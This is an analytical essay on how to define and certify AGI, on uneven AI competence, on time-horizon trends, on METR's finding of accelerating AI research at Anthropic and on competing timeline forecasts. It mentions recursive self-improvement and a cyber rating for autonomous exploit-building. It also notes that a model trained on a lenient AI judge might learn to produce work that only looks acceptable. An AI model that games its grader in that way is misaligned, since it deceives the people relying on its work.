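- **Autonomy:** whether it makes clear if a system has to set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- **Comparison:** whether it identifies the people or the standard that a system must match.
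- **Stability:** whether the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time, with any changes recorded and none applied to results already known.

The first two rows below give Aguilera Briones's own ratings. The other two apply the same rules to Huang's definition from March and to the Marcus–Brundage list.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
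| Outperforms humans at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Unstable |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Can create a $1 billion company | Partial | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Eight of the ten tasks | Partial | High | Partial | Partial | High |

Huang's standard covers one kind of achievement and leaves open how much a person may help, so it is less precise than its sum of money makes it sound. Gil Luria, an analyst who spoke to Roytburg, mentioned both a company that one person builds with a model and one that an agent builds alone, which are very different achievements. The ten tasks are a better test of generality because Marcus and Brundage fixed a wide range in advance, and a more stable one because the two published their later clarifications. The results still depend on judges' taste, since people can disagree about what counts as Oscar-calibre.

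Aguilera Briones also tested a claim similar to those made in September, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first definition in the table supported it. Approaches based on levels of ability, psychological profiles and learning efficiency did not, and the result under the charter was unclear without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The test used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's results would make the claim much stronger on learning efficiency today.

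The ratings are one person's judgement. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did the scoring, and accepts that other people need to apply the framework independently before it can be considered validated.

The other half of the framework is an unscored governance audit. It records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Under the original Microsoft terms, OpenAI wrote the definition, its board certified the result, and the company stood to gain. In 2025, certification moved from the board to a panel. In September 2026, Brockman and Huang each certified his own claim. OpenAI sells Astra, and Nvidia sells the chips that trained it and, according to The Next Web, invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

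Aguilera Briones stresses that a claim is not false just because the person making it has a stake in the verdict. Marcus also has a stake, since he has a reputation as a sceptic to protect and the ten tasks came from his own essays. Both sides of the bet must agree on the judges, which limits that problem.

OpenAI also announced that the same model, Astra, had reached another threshold, and this one had a definition. Astra was the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) explains that a model earns that rating if it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed the release and blocked the most advanced cyber abilities for ordinary customers. The rating would do far better than "AGI has arrived"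 on testability and autonomy, though not on generality, which a cybersecurity threshold doesn't need. It would do less well in the audit, because OpenAI wrote the rule, applied it and can revise it, and US government review before release was voluntary.

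## Is today's uneven competence a passing phase or a lasting pattern?

Leading AI models have proved famous conjectures, yet none of the models that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for an employee on any task. Researchers often use the term "jaggedness" for this mixture, in which a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem no harder. The jaggedness may disappear as models improve, or it may last as long as companies train AI the way they do now.

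### Three claims that can come apart

People who expect the unevenness to pass often treat three claims as one: that fast progress will continue, that weak areas will catch up with strong ones, and that reliability will catch up with average ability. Any one of them could be true while the others are false, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
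| Fast progress will continue | Time horizons keep doubling quickly on new and harder tasks | Several generations of models fall below the trend while spending keeps rising |
| Weak areas will catch up | Results improve faster on work that needs judgement than on work a program can check | The weak areas improve more slowly, or stall |
| Reliability will catch up | The 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon, and agents get better at telling which tasks they have failed | The two horizons grow at the same rate, or the 80% horizon lags further behind |

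Whether a skill is "catching up" also depends on the reference point. Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of 40 hours in programming and one hour in video editing, and both double every four months. After a year they will be 320 hours and eight hours. The programming horizon will still be 40 times as long, and at these rates video editing will never catch up. But video editing will reach today's programming level of 40 hours about 21 months from now. An employer who wants a video editor cares about that date, not about the gap with programming.

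The gap between fields may be much larger than that, since METR expects their time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings. The weaker field would be a little over three years behind if horizons double every four months, and nearly six years behind if they double every seven.

The same arithmetic applies to reliability. The agent described earlier has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. Its 80% horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach 12 hours, which would take about 13 months at four months per doubling. Reaching 99% reliability on 12-hour tasks would take more than 11 doublings, or nearly four years, although that estimate relies on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

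The 50% and 80% horizons may no longer be growing at the same rate. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* thought METR's 80% chart looked like stagnation after GPT-4, then a rapid rise, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. If so, reliability was falling further behind in early 2026. But other commenters suspected that measurement noise had raised the latest 50% figures, which would make reliability appear to fall further behind even if it had not.

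### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Growth that will later level off looks almost exactly like exponential growth at first. Take a horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months. After *t* months, it is:

exponential: H = 2^(*t*/4)

levelling off at a ceiling of *C* hours: H = *C* × 2^(*t*/4) ÷ (*C* − 1 + 2^(*t*/4))

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 200 hours |
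|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 49 |
| 36 | 512 | 339 | 144 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 804 | 191 |

After two years, the three horizons are 64, 60 and 49 hours. These are too close to distinguish with measurements as imprecise as METR's for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Two years after that, the highest horizon is more than 20 times the lowest.

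METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. It adds that when only the early part of a logistic curve is available, small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. This instability is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

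Saturation can also flatten a benchmark's scores while AI itself keeps improving.

To predict a slowdown before it appears in the data, forecasters need a theory of what has been driving the growth. *METR Time Horizons* offered one early in 2026. It attributed much of the recent speed, about tenfold growth a year compared with roughly threefold before 2024, to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once that training took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, companies would no longer be able to multiply it so cheaply, and growth would return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth in total computing power would also be limited, since continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

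This is a plausible account of how a fast trend could end, but the slowdown had not happened by late 2026. METR's November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months the post started from. It is too early to judge the forecast for 2027.

### Gaps that closed quickly

The strongest evidence that uneven competence is a passing phase is the recent rise in benchmark scores. With the provider adapter, the best ARC-AGI-3 score went from under 1% to 100% in eight months, and the best result on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%.

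The speed surprised even professional forecasters. By 5 March, less than two months after predicting a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, had raised the record from about five hours to 12. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

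Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year. The figure reported in November was about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The January forecast was too low, and the March one looks too high so far, although METR had changed its tasks and the newest models may do better. The episode is good evidence that experts underestimated the pace, but it also shows that a forecaster can easily overcorrect after one surprising result.

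Cotra also expected rapid change because long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Each step of a one-hour debugging job depends on the one before, but projects that take months usually consist of smaller jobs that several people can do in parallel. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage others and divide up the work, so a team of them might be able to make progress on a project of any size.

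Cotra thinks dividing a long project into separate jobs probably won't fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. The jobs must also be done reliably. If a project consists of 50 jobs and each has an independent 95% chance of success, all 50 will succeed only about 8% of the time, unless somebody catches and repairs the failures.

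Sceptics can reply that the record of closed gaps is selective. Companies can train for weaknesses they know about and can measure, so gaps should close first on well-known benchmarks. Some weaknesses have lasted longer. KataGo kept losing to newly trained attackers after nine rounds of repairs, and the newest agents in the Princeton tests were not consistently better at identifying their own failures. Both weaknesses concern robustness or reliability rather than average ability. The sceptics' objection applies less to the Remote Labor Index, because a program cannot grade its projects.

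### How fast is progress at Anthropic?

Progress could also continue because AI helps produce it. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

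Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure might be lower because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR took no payment and could publish its main conclusions freely, so its judgement carries more weight than a company's own statement. But outsiders can't check the redacted evidence and have to trust that judgement, and METR said that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how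 to interpret much of the redacted material.

A temporary jump could look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year, and one unusually large model adds another ten. Growth that year is twice the normal rate, even if it returns to ten points every year afterward. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to leaked information, belongs to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If Anthropic used more computing power than the trend implied, growth might slow again once its computing use returned to the trend.

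METR, which had access to the company's data on computing power, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that a single jump is a credible explanation only if one looks at public models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better successors.) Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A few more data points cannot rule out a temporary rise, but they make a single jump less likely.

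METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would require. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the company uses that power. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

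growth in capability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency

Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, so researchers must improve it three times as fast as before. They also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, a standard economic model gives:

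research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling output with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration, rising to perhaps ten times now, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. The calculation would also give a different answer if experiments mattered more than labour.

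If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation also includes an opposing effect: as good ideas become harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new rate. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is larger, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might have helped to answer this.

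Even if METR's estimate is right, it mainly supports the claim that fast progress will continue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and called the link to wider ability uncertain. Faster progress on such tasks could make a model's abilities more uneven. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

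### A different result at Google

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

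Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

The two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old rate. A company can also release models more often without each one being a larger improvement. Or AI's contribution may have grown since Google collected its data. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but neither rules out an acceleration that began in the autumn.

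Google's figures also show uneven competence within a single job. In September, 91% of its code changes had heavy AI involvement (about 75%), up from 44% in April, but around 88% of changes needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person. If both figures describe the same set of changes, at least 79% of them had heavy AI involvement and also needed repeated human help.

Google and Anthropic may have had different experiences. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together would make sense if one company had sped up a lot and others had not.

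### Why the unevenness might last

The main reason to expect a lasting pattern is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks a program can check. Suppose it costs one cent to check an attempt at a coding task and $50 for a lawyer to assess a memo. A budget of $1 million then pays for checking 100 million attempts at code but only 20,000 memos. As long as that cost difference remains, companies can improve AI systems much more cheaply in some areas than in others, and spending more may widen the gap in competence.

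People who expect weak areas to catch up reply that language models can do the assessing, which would make memos almost as easy to check as code. This would help if the assessments were accurate, but the Center for AI Safety's AI judge accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did. A model trained on such a judge's ratings might learn to produce work that only looks acceptable.

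They can also point out that skills may transfer from checkable work to other work. The evaluation designs that METR's staff graded did improve within a year, though the grades are too rough to show whether models improved faster at designing evaluations than at programming.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and distinguish what a system can do from how reliably it does it and how quickly people adopt it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working, rather than just replace a steam engine. On this view, a model's capability can jump in a few months while its effect on the economy grows much more slowly.

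Many people who expect AGI soon accept some version of this. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many of those least worried about catastrophe expect AGI very early but expect AI to transform the physical world very late. To make that gap concrete, Cotra suggests asking how much faster fields such as batteries and robotics would advance if AI could do all their intellectual work from 2028. The answer is the number of years of progress, at the old human pace, that they would make in each calendar year. People who answer "two" and "100" have very different expectations, even if they agree on when AGI will arrive.

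Revenue growth is some evidence against slow adoption. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in the part of 2026 he covers. Todd explains that part of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

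To see how the mix matters, suppose one company starts with 90% of sales and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Total sales will grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up.

Even so, such growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses barely use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that buying access is the easy part of adoption. A firm may spend heavily on AI while people still check everything it produces, as engineers at Google apparently do with most code changes. Revenue therefore shows that customers find the product useful, but it doesn't show that they trust it to work alone.

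But a slow economic effect would not show that AI systems are incompetent, because laws, habits and old software could delay the use of even a perfectly reliable system. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption could therefore be right even if weak areas and reliability both caught up quickly. Their argument about reliability is more relevant to uneven competence. In Kapoor's later tests with Rabanser, reliability lagged behind accuracy, which supports that argument for models released up to about mid-2026.

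### Forecasts of different events

Predictions of when AI will match people differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

Cotra's own definition of fully automated AI research shows how much can depend on one number. AI research would count as fully automated if progress slowed by less than 25% after the leading AI company dismissed all its technical staff. A much weaker milestone, which Cotra calls adequacy, would require only that the machines made some progress by themselves, however slow. No major industry has ever reached it. If nobody could do any farm work tomorrow, for example, tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall to zero.

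The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its latest predictions in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
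| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens this century |
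| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, if it happens this century |

The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 could both be right. AI research involves a lot of programming and experiments with measurable results, which suit current training methods. A milestone that covers every non-physical occupation is reached only when AI masters the last one. If AI reached the required level in 95% of them by 2030 but in the last only in 2050, the date would be 2050. The more uneven AI's competence remains, the further apart the two milestones will be.

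But definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The AI Futures Project also gives a substantial chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is at least roughly as demanding as beating 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, yet the other panel's median forecast for the latter is about two decades later. The AI Futures Project appears to expect that automated researchers would quickly fix AI's remaining weaknesses, and the panel evidently did not expect this to happen so fast.

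The two groups also had different evidence. The panel answered in April and May, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so some of its members might give earlier dates today. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their predictions in response to METR's findings, including the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. Their agreement counts for less than if each had reached the same view independently, because they were all reacting to one estimate for one company, and most of the evidence behind it is secret.
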